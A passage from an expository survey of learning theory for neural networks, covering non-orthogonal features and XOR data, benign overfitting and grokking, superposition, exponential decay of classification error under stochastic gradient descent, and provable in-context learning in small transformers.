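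In the multi-view model, images that contain all the features of their class are easy. Jiang and colleagues found instead that the networks were more confident about images with few features. A few features were very common and many were rare, and the difficult images tended to contain many rare ones. Photographs with the fewest features looked alike, while those with the most features included unusual objects and viewpoints.

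The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a feature. The multi-view model counts only the features of the correct class, whereas this count includes every direction the networks use, whichever class it belongs to. A photograph that looks a little like a car, a ship and a truck would get a high count and be hard to classify. Other findings fit the race between features fairly well. Features that appeared in more images were learned by more networks, and networks that shared many features tended to make the same mistakes.

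Jiang and colleagues propose replacing the two kinds of example with "dominant" images, which have a few common features, and "rare" images, which have many uncommon ones. In their model, a network learns each feature with a probability proportional to its frequency. They assume this rule because it matches their measurements and do not derive it from gradient descent, so there is not yet a training proof for this more realistic description of the data.

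## Features that are not orthogonal

Allen-Zhu and Li's proof for multi-view data relies on orthogonal features. If two unit-length feature directions u and v instead have an inner product of 0.4, moving a filter by 0.1u raises its response to u by 0.1 and to v by 0.04.

The overlap between u and v doesn't shrink as the dimension grows, unlike the overlap between noise vectors, so a proof can't treat it as a small error. We can still write a filter as its starting value plus multiples of u, v and the noise vectors, but a feature's multiple no longer equals the change in the filter's response to that feature. If the filter moves by γ₁u + γ₂v, its response to v changes by γ₂ + 0.4γ₁, so that response can grow even if γ₂ stays at zero.

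When two features u and v are not orthogonal, the effect on training depends on their labels. If both belong to the same class, learning either helps with the other, but a filter may settle between them without learning either properly. If they belong to opposite classes, learning u produces an unwanted response to v, and gradient descent then pushes the filter in the direction of −v. The coefficient of v can rise and fall during training, so a lower bound proved at one step may not hold later.

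### XOR data

The main test case is XOR data, in which the label depends on whether two properties agree. (XOR stands for "exclusive or".) Suppose that a program has to recognise whether the headlights in a photograph of a car suit the time of day. The direction a stands for night and −a for day, while the perpendicular direction b stands for lit headlights and −b for unlit ones. The signal is one of four sums, which we can write in terms of u = a + b and v = a − b:

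| | Headlights on (+b) | Headlights off (−b) |
|---|---|---|
| Night (+a) | u, label +1 | v, label −1 |
| Day (−a) | −v, label −1 | −u, label +1 |

These are the corners of a rectangle centred on the origin, with sides of length 2‖a‖ and 2‖b‖. Diagonally opposite corners have the same label. Noise turns each corner into a cluster of examples.

No linear classifier gets all four corners right. A linear classifier computes a score ⟨w, x⟩ + c, so its scores for u and −u add up to 2c, as do its scores for v and −v. If all four answers were right, the first sum would be positive and the second negative, but the two sums are equal. The best it can do is three corners. Without the constant c, it gets exactly half of the examples right, because replacing x by −x reverses the score but leaves the label unchanged.

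The vectors u and v have the same length, and the angle θ between them satisfies

cos θ = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²).

The diagonals of the rectangle, a + b and a − b, are orthogonal only if it is a square. But nightfall (a) changes a photograph much more than a pair of headlights (b) does, so the sides are unequal. If ‖a‖ = 3 and ‖b‖ = 1, the cosine between the diagonals is 0.8 and the angle is 37 degrees. A night photograph with headlights then looks much like one without, although their labels differ.

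### How filters specialise

*Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) uses this rectangle in the two-patch model. One patch of each input is u, −u, v or −v, and the other is Gaussian noise perpendicular to a and b. A small fraction p of the labels are wrong. The network is the one Kou and colleagues used, with half its filters for the label +1 and half for −1.

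A ReLU filter can't respond to both u and −u, so the network needs some +1 filters that respond to u and others that respond to −u. The random starting weights provide both. Meng and colleagues prove that a +1 filter aligns more and more with u if its response to u starts out positive, and with −u if that response starts out negative. The −1 filters divide between v and −v in the same way.

Each +1 filter also has to avoid learning v. We can follow this in a small example with cos θ = 0.4 and signals of length 1. At every step, each cluster that activates the filter adds 0.1 times the cluster's signal to it if the label is +1, and subtracts the same amount if the label is −1. The example ignores noise and assumes that all training examples contribute equally to the updates.

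| Step | Response to u | Response to v | Coefficient of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.07 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.43 | −0.05 | −0.3 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.09 | −0.2 |

The response to v stays close to zero, because the v photographs activate the filter and push the response down when it is positive, and the −v photographs activate the filter and push it back up when it is negative. Every step along u adds to the response to v, so the coefficient of v zigzags downwards to compensate. In the long run, the response to u grows 1 − cos²θ times as fast as it would with orthogonal features, which is 84% as fast here and 36% as fast at a cosine of 0.8.

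In real training, the pull gᵢ differs between examples. While a +1 filter responds to both u and v, the u examples raise its response to u, and the v examples lower it by cos θ times as much for the same gᵢ. If gᵢ is larger for the v examples, the response to u could fall overall. Meng and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no gᵢ is more than about twice as large as another. In the worst case, the net push is therefore proportional to 1 − 2cos θ, which is positive only if cos θ is below 1/2. Their first theorem assumes this condition, which allows a to be up to 1.7 times as long as b. Kou and colleagues' corresponding bound on the ratio, 148, would have required cos θ to be below 1/148.

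### The threshold for benign overfitting

For cosines below 1/2, the result is almost the same as the theorem of Kou and colleagues for a single feature. Let ‖μ‖ be the common length of u and v. Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem requires d to be at least of order n² and n‖μ‖²/σ_p². The network then fits the training data, and its test error again depends on n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d). The error is close to p, with the same kind of exponential bound, when this ratio is above one constant, and exceeds p by at least a fixed amount when the ratio is below another constant.

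Each filter learns its signal from about a quarter of the training set, so its response to that signal is still of order n·SNR². The leakage of memorised noise is also of the same order as before. Up to constant factors, a problem that no linear classifier can solve therefore needs no more examples than one that a linear classifier can solve.

Meng and colleagues' threshold is about d examples if ‖μ‖ and σ_p are constants. They compare this with kernel methods, which need more than d² examples for a related XOR problem, but call the comparison informal because the data differ. A more basic problem is that their theorem requires n to be below about √d, so it doesn't cover training sets of size d.

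Comparing the gᵢ of two individual examples is too pessimistic for larger cosines, because the growth of a response depends on sums over whole clusters. The second theorem of Meng and colleagues instead uses a method they call virtual sequence comparison. They define a virtual gᵢ for each training example that depends only on the example's own noise and the starting weights, as if the network fitted the example purely by memorising its background. The virtual values stay within a relative error of about n/d of the real ones. Unlike the real ones, they are independent of one another, so their sums over two clusters are proportional to the cluster sizes, up to a relative error of about 1/√n. The net push is then close to 1 − cos θ, and the proof works as long as 1 − cos θ is larger than this error. This covers cosines as high as 1 − 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

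The theorem requires a much larger dimension, of order n³m³‖μ‖²/σ_p², and much larger starting weights. Leaving out logarithms, it guarantees a low error if ‖μ‖⁴(1 − cos θ)² ≥ m²σ_p⁴d and a high error if ‖μ‖⁴ ≤ mσ_p⁴d. With 40 filters per class and a cosine of 0.8, these limits on ‖μ‖⁴ differ by a factor of 1,000, and the theorem doesn't cover values between them.

Neither limit contains n. With these starting weights, a filter's initial random part responds to a new background with a strength of about nm/√d, which exceeds the leakage from memorised noise. This response and the signal response both grow in proportion to n, so n cancels out of their ratio.

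Meng and colleagues ran simulations with a cosine of 0.8 and small starting weights, with a standard deviation of 0.01. They flipped 10% of the labels and trained 40 filters per class for 200 steps. In one set of runs, they fixed d at 200 and varied the signal length and the number of examples n, with n ranging from 4 to 598. In the other, they fixed n at 80 and varied d from 10 to 406. When they plotted n against σ_p⁴d/‖μ‖⁴, settings with equal test accuracy lay along straight lines, as they should if accuracy depends only on n‖μ‖⁴/(σ_p⁴d). The threshold of the first theorem seems to hold at an angle that its proof doesn't cover, and for training sets far larger than √d. The simulations also test how the threshold depends on n, which Kou and colleagues kept fixed in theirs.

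### Fitting first, generalising later

*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies XOR data without separate patches. Each input is one of four cluster centres plus standard Gaussian noise in all d coordinates. The centres are ±μ₁ for the label +1 and ±μ₂ for the label −1, and a small fraction p of the labels are wrong. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ have the same length ‖μ‖ and are orthogonal, although a footnote extends the result to nearly orthogonal centres.

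They proved that such a network fits its training data well before it generalises:

- After one step of gradient descent, it classifies every training example as labelled, including the mislabelled ones, but it is right on only about half of new examples.
- From step C·n^0.01 to step √n, where C is an unspecified constant, it still fits every training label. Its error on new examples with correct labels is now at most exp(−c·n^2.01) for some constant c, which is practically zero.

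Researchers call this kind of delayed generalisation grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it for transformers trained on small algorithmic data sets. Some earlier explanations relied on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but the network here is trained without it.

The delay arises because the network starts out as a linear classifier. The starting weights are so small that, after one step, each filter is essentially a signed sum of the training examples that activated it. Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, the filters with positive and negative output weights combine into a linear function when there are many of them:

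f(x) ≈ (η/8n)·⟨Σ yᵢxᵢ, x⟩.

This is close to the memorising filter from the cars and cats example, so it matches every training label. On new data, it does no better than any other linear classifier without a constant term.

In the linearly separable data of Frei and colleagues, the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ contains about n copies of the signal, so the same classifier would generalise given a strong enough signal. With XOR data, the clusters at μ₁ and −μ₁ have the same label, so their contributions to the sum almost cancel.

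Over the next few steps, the filters specialise. At the start, each positive filter is by chance active on slightly more examples from one of the clusters μ₁ and −μ₁ than from the other, and this small lead determines which of the two it learns. Xu and colleagues prove that the average alignment of the filters that learn μ₁ grows at least in proportion to the number of steps t. The negative filters' average alignment with μ₁ grows at most like 1 + t√(log n/n) in the same units, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, these bounds are 20 and 1.6 after 20 steps, ignoring constants, so the positive filters determine the answer for new examples near μ₁.

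For 10,000 examples, n^0.01 is about 1.1, so the proven delay is close to the constant C. In simulations, the decision boundary had the XOR shape by step 15, and a smaller step size delayed both fitting and generalisation.

The training loss stays close to its starting value of 0.69 during all this. Each ‖xᵢ‖² is about d, so by the formula above, the margin of a training example after one step is about ηd/(8n). The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(Cnd), so this margin is at most 1/(8Cn²), and the margins are still tiny after √n steps. The theorem therefore describes grokking at the very beginning of training, before the network is confident about any example.

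The proof depends on the margins being small, which keeps all the gᵢ nearly equal, so the mislabelled examples can't gain extra influence. Xu and colleagues leave open what happens after √n steps.

The table compares the conditions for XOR data, leaving out constants and logarithms. For Xu and colleagues, σ_p is 1.

| | Meng and colleagues, cos θ < 1/2 | Meng and colleagues, larger cos θ | Xu and colleagues |
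|---|---|---|---|
| Signal and noise | Separate patches | Separate patches | Added together |
| Highest cosine | 1/2 | 1 − 1/√n | Close to 0 |
| Dimension d at least | n² and n‖μ‖²/σ_p² | n³m³‖μ‖²/σ_p² | n²‖μ‖² |
| Low error if | n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ σ_p⁴d | ‖μ‖⁴(1 − cos θ)² ≥ m²σ_p⁴d | ‖μ‖⁴ ≥ n^1.02·d |
| Fit to training data | Loss below ε | Loss below ε | All labels matched |

Xu and colleagues need a much stronger signal. Their condition makes n‖μ‖⁴/d at least n^2.02, or about 11,000 for 100 examples, whereas Meng and colleagues' threshold is a constant. Together with the condition on d, Xu and colleagues' signal condition also requires at least n^5.02 dimensions, or about 10¹⁰ for 100 examples. Under these stronger assumptions, they can say when the network generalises, while Meng and colleagues describe only the outcome of long training.

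An even stronger signal can prevent the overfitting. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett for the same clusters with centres farther from the origin. It shows that if training stops early, the network classifies new examples correctly without fitting the wrong labels.

In *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, Braun and Imaizumi (2026) removed the gaps between the clusters. Their inputs are drawn from a single standard Gaussian distribution, and the label depends on whether the first two coordinates have the same sign. As a result, many examples lie very close to the boundary between the labels. The strength of the signal in this setting varies widely from neuron to neuron, so they followed four blocks of neurons, one for each signal direction, and proved that the blocks grow at nearly equal rates.

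The network needs only about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, but the bound on its loss is of order 1/√(log log d). Leaving out constants, that is 0.62 for a million dimensions and 0.43 for 10¹⁰⁰. The bound is weak because of the examples near the boundary. If an example is farther from the boundary, the network almost certainly classifies it correctly. The four directions are again orthogonal or opposite, and each training step uses fresh examples, so the analysis doesn't involve memorisation.

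### More than two overlapping features

At most d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, so if a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, some of the feature directions are not orthogonal to each other. Large networks may represent far more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of this possibility, reports that researchers have decomposed activations of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into 34 million directions. The researchers chose that number when they trained the decomposition, so it is not a count of the model's features.

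When many features push the output the same way, filters may fail to specialise. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu, 2024) studies targets that are sums of r terms, each depending on one hidden direction of a Gaussian input. It assumes unlimited data and a loss that lets each neuron learn independently. If the directions are orthogonal, the one closest to a neuron at the start stays closest, and the neuron converges to it. About r log r neurons are then enough to find all r directions.

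They then gave every pair of directions the same inner product β. For a link function that is a single Hermite polynomial of degree k ≥ 3, the average of the directions becomes a local minimum of the loss when β exceeds

(k − 2)/(r + k − 2).

For k = 3, this threshold is 1/3 with two directions, 1/11 with ten and about 0.01 with a hundred. In simulations with two directions, neurons started going to the average at a value of β close to the threshold, and their alignments did not change steadily on the way. But overlap doesn't make the early search much slower. For any fixed set of linearly independent directions with non-negative inner products, a neuron that starts out leaning slightly towards all of them finds the subspace they span in a time of the same order as for a single direction.

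Overlap between features can also help learning. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, analysed a network that learns tasks in sequence while continuing to train on data from earlier ones. Each task k has a unit feature direction vₖ, and the inner products between directions can take any non-negative values. With a cubic activation, task p contributes to the learning of task k in proportion to αₚ³·⟨vₚ, vₖ⟩, where αₚ is the strength of task p's signal. If task p's signal is three times as strong as task k's and their directions have an inner product of 0.3, task p contributes about eight times as much to learning task k as task k itself does.

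In simulations with three tasks, the weakest signal did not overcome noise memorisation in any task order when the inner product between the tasks' features was 0.1. When the inner product was 0.3, the weakest signal overcame noise memorisation provided that the task with the strongest signal came first. These overlaps help because the feature for a positive label points in a similar direction in every task. The theorem excludes negative inner products.

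Ding and colleagues also assume that the noise is orthogonal to every feature, but the covariance matrix they give, I − Σ vₘvₘᵀ, ensures this only when the features are orthogonal to each other. If they aren't, the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, so it can't be the covariance of any noise. Projecting ordinary Gaussian noise onto the subspace orthogonal to all the features would give the noise they intended.

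*Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025) studies the transfer of a network's weights from one task to another, and allows a more specific overlap between the tasks' signals. The signals are s + t₁ and s + t₂, where the shared part s is perpendicular to both t₁ and t₂. If t₁ and t₂ are also perpendicular to each other and all three parts have the same length, the signals have a cosine of 1/2. The next section covers work by Bu and colleagues, who allow overlapping concept vectors in a transformer.

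Another approach is to find neurons for which the overlap hardly matters. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) analyses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into separate features. For each feature, the proof uses a neuron that starts out well aligned with that feature and only weakly with all the others. The proof also keeps the output small so that the neurons learn almost independently.

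Many new proofs still assume that features don't overlap at all. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) analysed how a pretrained network learns one additional feature, and assumed that this feature and the existing ones are orthonormal (orthogonal and of length 1). They say a much weaker condition on the angles would be enough, as long as the new feature's signal dominates. Their experiments used 21 random feature directions in 500 dimensions. Such directions aren't exactly orthogonal, but the cosine between two of them is typically only about 0.04, so the experiments don't test strong overlap.

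*One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) also assumes that word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a transformer, are orthogonal. For a vocabulary of N words, this requires at least 2N dimensions, because the model gives each word one embedding for its own position and another for its role as the previous word, and all of these vectors must be orthogonal. The paper mentions only that at least N dimensions are needed.

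## Proving that the 0-1 loss falls exponentially

In Kou and colleagues' theorem, gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε to reduce the training loss to ε. Mistakes can disappear much sooner, because a prediction is right as soon as its margin is positive. For some data sources, the test error falls exponentially with the number of training steps T, even though the loss approaches its minimum only at a rate of 1/T or 1/√T.

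Kou and colleagues' test error bound also contains an exponential in the number of examples n. But their theorem requires d to be larger than n², so n can't keep growing for a fixed data source. In the results below, the data source is fixed and only the amount of training grows.

### Why mistakes can disappear faster than the loss

Suppose n people label the same photograph of a car, and each of them wrongly answers "cat" with probability 0.1. We could use their answers to estimate this probability, or take the majority answer. The estimate has an average squared error of 0.09/n. The majority is wrong with probability at most exp(−0.32n), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages. Going from 25 to 50 people only halves the squared error, from 0.0036 to 0.0018, but it reduces the bound on a wrong majority from about 0.03% to 0.00001%.

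Minimising the logistic loss is like estimating the probability of each label. With 10% wrong labels, the loss is lowest only when every car has a score of exactly log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The 0-1 loss is the same for any positive score on a car, so minimising it is like taking the majority label.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier that computes a score ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ from fixed features φ(x) of length at most R. Moving the weights by a distance r changes no score by more than rR. If some reference weights give every input a score of the correct sign and of size at least s, then all weights in the ball of radius s/R around them make the same predictions. After T random examples, the trained weights are typically still about 1/√T from their limit, so the loss falls slowly. But the probability that they lie outside the ball can fall exponentially with T.

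### The hard low-noise condition

The majority vote works well because an error rate of 0.1 is far from one half. If people were wrong 49% of the time, the bound would be exp(−0.0002n), and we would need about 23,000 people to bring the bound below 1%. If the error rates come arbitrarily close to one half, some photographs remain undecided however many labels we collect.

The hard low-noise condition excludes such inputs. It requires a constant h > 0 such that

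|P(y = +1 | x) − P(y = −1 | x)| ≥ h

for practically every input x. If a fraction p of the labels are wrong at random, h is 1 − 2p, or 0.8 for p = 0.1. Bu and colleagues trace the condition to work by Mammen and Tsybakov in 1999 and by Massart and Nédélec in 2006. A weaker version allows ambiguous inputs but requires the share of inputs with a difference below h to shrink like a power of h. This improves on the usual rates but doesn't make them exponential.

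Earlier researchers had used the hard condition to prove exponential rates for classifiers that minimise a regularised training loss exactly. Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach (2017), in *Exponential Convergence of Testing Error for Stochastic Gradient Methods*, extended this to stochastic gradient descent with the squared loss and a new example at every step. They consider the condition realistic when the classes are very different, such as cars and pedestrians.

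Even with clean labels, the classifier must be able to keep its scores away from zero. In the zero-margin XOR data of Braun and Imaizumi, the labels contain no noise, so h = 1, but inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary on both sides, and a continuous score must pass through zero at the boundary. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues therefore assume that the regularised solution gives every input a score with the correct sign and a size of at least h/2. With randomly flipped labels, this assumption holds if there is a gap between the two classes and the features are rich enough.

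### Exponential rates for stochastic gradient descent

The usual way to bound the test error is to bound the test loss first. In general, the excess error is at most about the square root of the excess loss, so a loss within 1/T of its minimum only guarantees an error within 1/√T of the best possible. Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues instead bound the distance between the weights and the regularised solution. With a constant step size and a final classifier that averages the weights from the second half of training, the excess error is at most 4·exp(−cT) for some constant c, once T is large enough.

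*Stochastic Gradient Descent with Exponential Convergence Rates of Expected Classification Errors* (Nitanda and Suzuki, 2018) proved a similar result for a class of losses that includes the logistic loss. Nitanda and Suzuki add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, and their proof has three steps.

1. For a small enough λ, the minimiser w_λ of the penalised loss makes the best possible prediction on every input. So do all weights within a distance s/(2R) of it, where s = log((1 + h)/(1 − h)). For 10% wrong labels, s is 2.2.
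2. The average of the final weights over all possible sequences of training examples converges to w_λ. After enough steps, it is within half of that distance.
3. The weights from a single run are almost certainly within the other half of the distance from this average.

The third step uses a martingale, a random sequence whose next value is on average equal to its present one. Here the sequence is the expected final weights given the first t of the T training examples, as t goes from 0 to T. It starts at the average over all runs and ends at the weights of the actual run. Each example can move it by at most about 1/(λT), because the penalty and the shrinking step size limit that example's influence. The squares of the T moves therefore add up to at most about 1/(λ²T), and a standard inequality bounds the probability that the final weights differ from their average by a fixed amount or more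 by 2·exp(−cλ²T).

This exponentially small number is the probability of an unlucky training run. In all other runs, the classifier has exactly the lowest possible error, but its loss stays slightly above the minimum because λ is constant and the weights converge to w_λ instead of the minimiser of the unpenalised loss.

The constants in the bound are large, so for a Gaussian kernel with 10% wrong labels and λ = 0.01, the version for averaged weights guarantees an excess error below 1% only after about 100 million steps. Nitanda and Suzuki also trained linear classifiers on two-dimensional data for 20,000 steps. With 10% wrong labels, the classifier reached the best possible error early in training, well before the loss converged. With more wrong labels, the error fell more slowly.

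*Exponential Convergence Rates of Classification Errors on Learning with SGD* (2019) extends the result to classifiers that approximate a kernel with a finite number of random features. Once there are enough features, adding more doesn't change the exponential rate at which the classification error falls, but the rate for the loss generally depends on the number of features.

### Prompts built from concepts

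The classifiers above all have fixed features and a convex loss. Bu and colleagues proved an exponential rate for a small transformer that has neither. The transformer performs in-context learning, which means it works out a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, given "eagle: bird, wolf: mammal, sparrow: bird, horse:", it should answer "mammal".

Their data source represents words and labels as vectors. Each concept has two word features, μ⁺ and μ⁻, such as "bird" and "mammal". The two features have equal length and a positive inner product, as do the concept's two label vectors, q⁺ and q⁻. Features of different concepts are orthogonal. A word is a sum of features plus Gaussian noise, so "eagle" can contain both "bird" and "predator". All the words in a prompt share one concept. The last word is the query, and the correct answer is its value for this concept, +1 or −1.

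The network processes a prompt in three steps.

1. The attention layer multiplies the query by a matrix W_Q and each example word by a matrix W_K, then takes inner products to get one score per example. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
2. The network averages the label vectors of the examples using these weights.
3. A layer of m ReLU neurons reads the average. Each neuron has a fixed positive or negative output weight, and the sign of the total is the answer.

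Training changes W_Q, W_K and the neurons' input weights. It uses the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights and draws new prompts at every step.

### Half-sums and half-differences

Overlap between features makes their coefficients hard to track, as the XOR proofs showed. Here a change of basis removes the problem. For each concept, define

a = (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2 and b = (μ⁺ − μ⁻)/2,

so that μ⁺ = a + b and μ⁻ = a − b. The inner product of a and b is (‖μ⁺‖² − ‖μ⁻‖²)/4, which is zero because the two features have the same length. The half-sum a is what birds and mammals have in common, and the sign of b tells them apart.

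The lengths of a and b follow from the squared length of each feature, ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², and the inner product of the two features, ‖a‖² − ‖b‖². If the features have length 10 and a cosine of 0.5, the squared length is 100 and the inner product is 50, so ‖a‖² = 75 and ‖b‖² = 25. For features of a fixed length, b, the part that carries the label, gets shorter as the overlap grows.

The same change of basis would simplify XOR data less, because XOR data also contains the vectors −u and −v, which makes the label depend on the signs of both coordinates. In the prompts, a always has a positive sign, so b alone determines the label.

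Bu and colleagues use the new basis to describe the expectation of the attention matrices over the random batches. In 1,000 dimensions, W_Q has a million entries, but by symmetry its expectation needs only 1,000 coefficients, one for each basis direction. With two concepts, only the two coefficients for the b directions can grow, and the penalty shrinks the others.

Every word in the prompt contains a, so a adds the same amount to the score of every example. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the coefficients for a don't grow.

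### How attention and neurons learn together

Attention should favour the examples that have the same value as the query. If half of the examples match, their total weight is

ω = e^z/(e^z + e^(−z)),

where z measures how strongly W_Q and W_K respond to b. Both matrices start as σ₀ times the identity matrix, which gives z = σ₀²‖b‖². For σ₀ = 0.1 and ‖b‖² = 25, z is 0.25 and ω is 62%, so the network favours matching examples before any training. If z rises to 2, ω becomes 98%.

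We can split the label vectors in the same way, into a half-sum c and a half-difference d. The weighted average of the labels is then c + (2ω − 1)·y·d, where y is the correct answer. When ω is 62%, the d term, which carries the answer, has about a quarter of its full strength. The push on each neuron along d is proportional to 2ω − 1, so sharper attention helps the neurons learn. The push on the attention matrices in turn depends on how well the neurons already respond to d. It also contains the factor ω(1 − ω), which becomes small once attention is accurate.

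This feedback starts in the wrong direction if the neurons' random starting weights favour the wrong answer overall. Gradient descent then weakens the attention to matching examples while it shifts the neurons towards the right answer. Once the neurons favour the right answer, they and the attention improve together. The theorem requires the neurons' starting weights to have a very small standard deviation σ₁, so that this shift happens before the attention has lost much of its initial advantage.

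The identity initialisation is therefore an important assumption. If W_Q and W_K started as independent random matrices, attention would not reliably favour matching examples, so the neurons would have no consistent signal to learn from.

### From the average run to the actual run

The rest of the proof follows Nitanda and Suzuki. Bu and colleagues first show that, after a waiting time T̂, a network with the expected weights would make no mistakes. They then show that the same holds for all weights within some distance ν of the expected ones. Finally, they use the martingale bound to show that the weights of an actual run almost certainly lie within that distance.

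The first and last of these steps are harder for a transformer. Nitanda and Suzuki know where the average weights are heading because their loss is convex and has a single minimum. Bu and colleagues have to follow the coefficients instead, using update rules that evaluate the average gradient at the average weights. In a non-linear network, that gradient differs from the average of the gradients over different runs. The approximation is good if the runs stay close together, which is one reason the proof needs very low noise.

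The result, their Theorem 2, is that for T ≥ T̂ the test error is at most

exp(−C₂ν²mλ²(t₀ + T) / (K₁‖q‖²((L − 1)‖μ‖² + 1))).

Here K₁ is the number of concepts, L is the number of examples in a prompt, ‖μ‖ and ‖q‖ are the lengths of the word and label features, and C₂ is an unspecified constant. t₀ comes from the step size, 2/(λ(t₀ + t)) at step t. The number of steps needed to reach a test error of ε is proportional to log(1/ε), so reaching 0.01% error takes about twice as many steps as reaching 1%.

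The theorem can only hold for prompts in which at least one example has the same value as the query. The network computes its answer only from the labels of the examples, so if all of them are birds, it gives practically the same answer for an eagle and a horse. Suppose each of four examples is independently a bird or a mammal with equal probability. Then no example matches the query in one prompt out of 16, so the test error can't fall below about 6%. Bu and colleagues state this requirement only in a later result about shifted test prompts.

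### The simulation and the size of the constants

Bu and colleagues simulated two concepts with features of length 10 and a cosine of 0.5, plus 100 irrelevant features, in 1,000 dimensions. Each prompt contained four examples, and the network had 50 neurons. They set σ₀ to 0.1, σ₁ to 0.01, λ to 0.002, t₀ to 10,000 and the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. They trained the network for 100 epochs, each defined in their algorithm as one batch of 16 prompts. The losses fell quickly, and the coefficients developed in line with the theory.

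The simulation does not meet the theorem's conditions. With a failure probability of 1%, σ₁ is almost 200 times the largest value allowed and the noise is 100 times too strong, even if the unspecified constant in the conditions is only 1.

If we lower σ₁ to an allowed value of 0.00005 and keep the other settings, the bound on the test error falls below 1% after roughly 10¹⁷ steps, ignoring C₂. Nearly all of these steps come from the martingale bound. The waiting time T̂ is at most about 20 steps by the paper's formula, again ignoring a constant. The martingale bound would therefore have to be improved for the theorem to describe training runs of realistic length. For now, the theorem establishes how the number of steps depends on ε but doesn't predict how long training takes.

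The noise level also differs from that in the earlier results. In the simulation, a noise vector has a length of about 0.3 and a feature has a length of 10, so the SNR is about 30. The noise would have to exceed 500 standard deviations in one direction to turn a bird into a mammal. Gaussian noise can be this large, so an error of exactly zero is an idealisation. Bu and colleagues consider such low noise reasonable for language but not for images. Because training uses new prompts at every step, the theorem doesn't address benign overfitting.

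### Log(1/ε) prompts or 1/ε²

Bu and colleagues compare their result with the closest earlier one, from *How Do Nonlinear Transformers Learn and Generalize in In-Context Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024). That paper also analysed a one-layer transformer with softmax attention and ReLU neurons. Each input contains one relevant pattern and a weaker irrelevant one, and all the patterns are orthogonal. Each task uses two relevant patterns, with one labelled +1 and the other −1. After training on a small share of the possible tasks, the transformer can perform the others from examples in the prompt.

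According to Bu and colleagues, the earlier analysis requires on the order of 1/ε² training prompts, while theirs requires on the order of log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes 10,000 times as many prompts in the earlier analysis and twice as many in theirs. They call the comparison informal, and the table shows why.

| | Li and colleagues | Bu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | All orthogonal | Overlapping pairs |
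| Training loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss with a penalty |
| Meaning of ε | Average hinge loss on new prompts | Probability of a wrong answer |
| Label of a feature | Can change between prompts | Always the same |
| Attention matrices trained | Query, key and value | Query and key |
| Training prompts | Order 1/ε² | Order log(1/ε) |

The most important difference is in what ε measures. Li and colleagues bound the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which, like the logistic loss, can be well above zero even when every answer is correct. This is a stricter measure than the error rate, so part of the gap between the two rates may be the usual difference between loss and error.

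Their tasks also depend more on the prompt. The same pattern can have the label +1 in one prompt and −1 in another, so the network has to use the labels of the examples. In Bu and colleagues' data, a bird always has the same label, and the network needs the examples mainly to identify which concept matters. Their network would probably handle swapped labels too, since it copies the labels of matching examples, but the theorem doesn't cover this case.

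### Test prompts that differ from the training prompts

Bu and colleagues also prove that the trained network can handle some kinds of prompts it has never seen. The number of examples can change, and some concepts can become more common than others. The features can also change. Each new half-sum can be any combination of the old half-sums with non-negative coefficients, and each new half-difference can be any such combination of the old half-differences. The result excludes negative coefficients because they could reverse the labels.

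They tested three kinds of shift in simulations with the same training settings as before:

- prompts with two or five examples instead of four;
- an 80:20 mix of the two concepts instead of an equal one;
- features with exchanged half-differences, so that the first concept uses a₁ ± b₂ and the second a₂ ± b₁.

The trained network also worked on these prompts, because attention compares only the b parts of words. Training never links b₁ to a₁, so a word that combines a₁ with b₂ still matches other words with the same sign of b₂.

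The formal result also requires each new half-difference to be at least as long as the new half-sum. The exchanged features don't satisfy this, since ‖b‖² is 25 and ‖a‖² is 75. The training features never satisfy it either, because a positive inner product between μ⁺ and μ⁻ makes a longer than b. The simulations therefore suggest that the network tolerates changes in the features beyond those the proof covers.

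The assumption that concepts are exactly orthogonal is harder to relax. It rules out superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The change of basis also works for only two features per concept. If a concept had three features, such as "bird", "mammal" and "fish", a single sign could no longer distinguish them, and the proof would have to track several differences at once.

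### Adding the query back to the answer

The transformer in the 2024 paper lacks a residual stream, the connection that adds a layer's input to its output. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) include one in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, along with layer normalisation, which here rescales the attention output to length 1. They study factual recall, in which a model given "Japan Tokyo France Paris China" should answer "Beijing".

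Earlier experiments had suggested that language models solve some tasks of this kind by forming a task vector for, say, "capital of" and adding it to the vector for "China". In the 2025 data model, a is the task vector and ±b distinguishes the possible answers. A word such as "China" contains 0.1a + b, and the answer is a + b.

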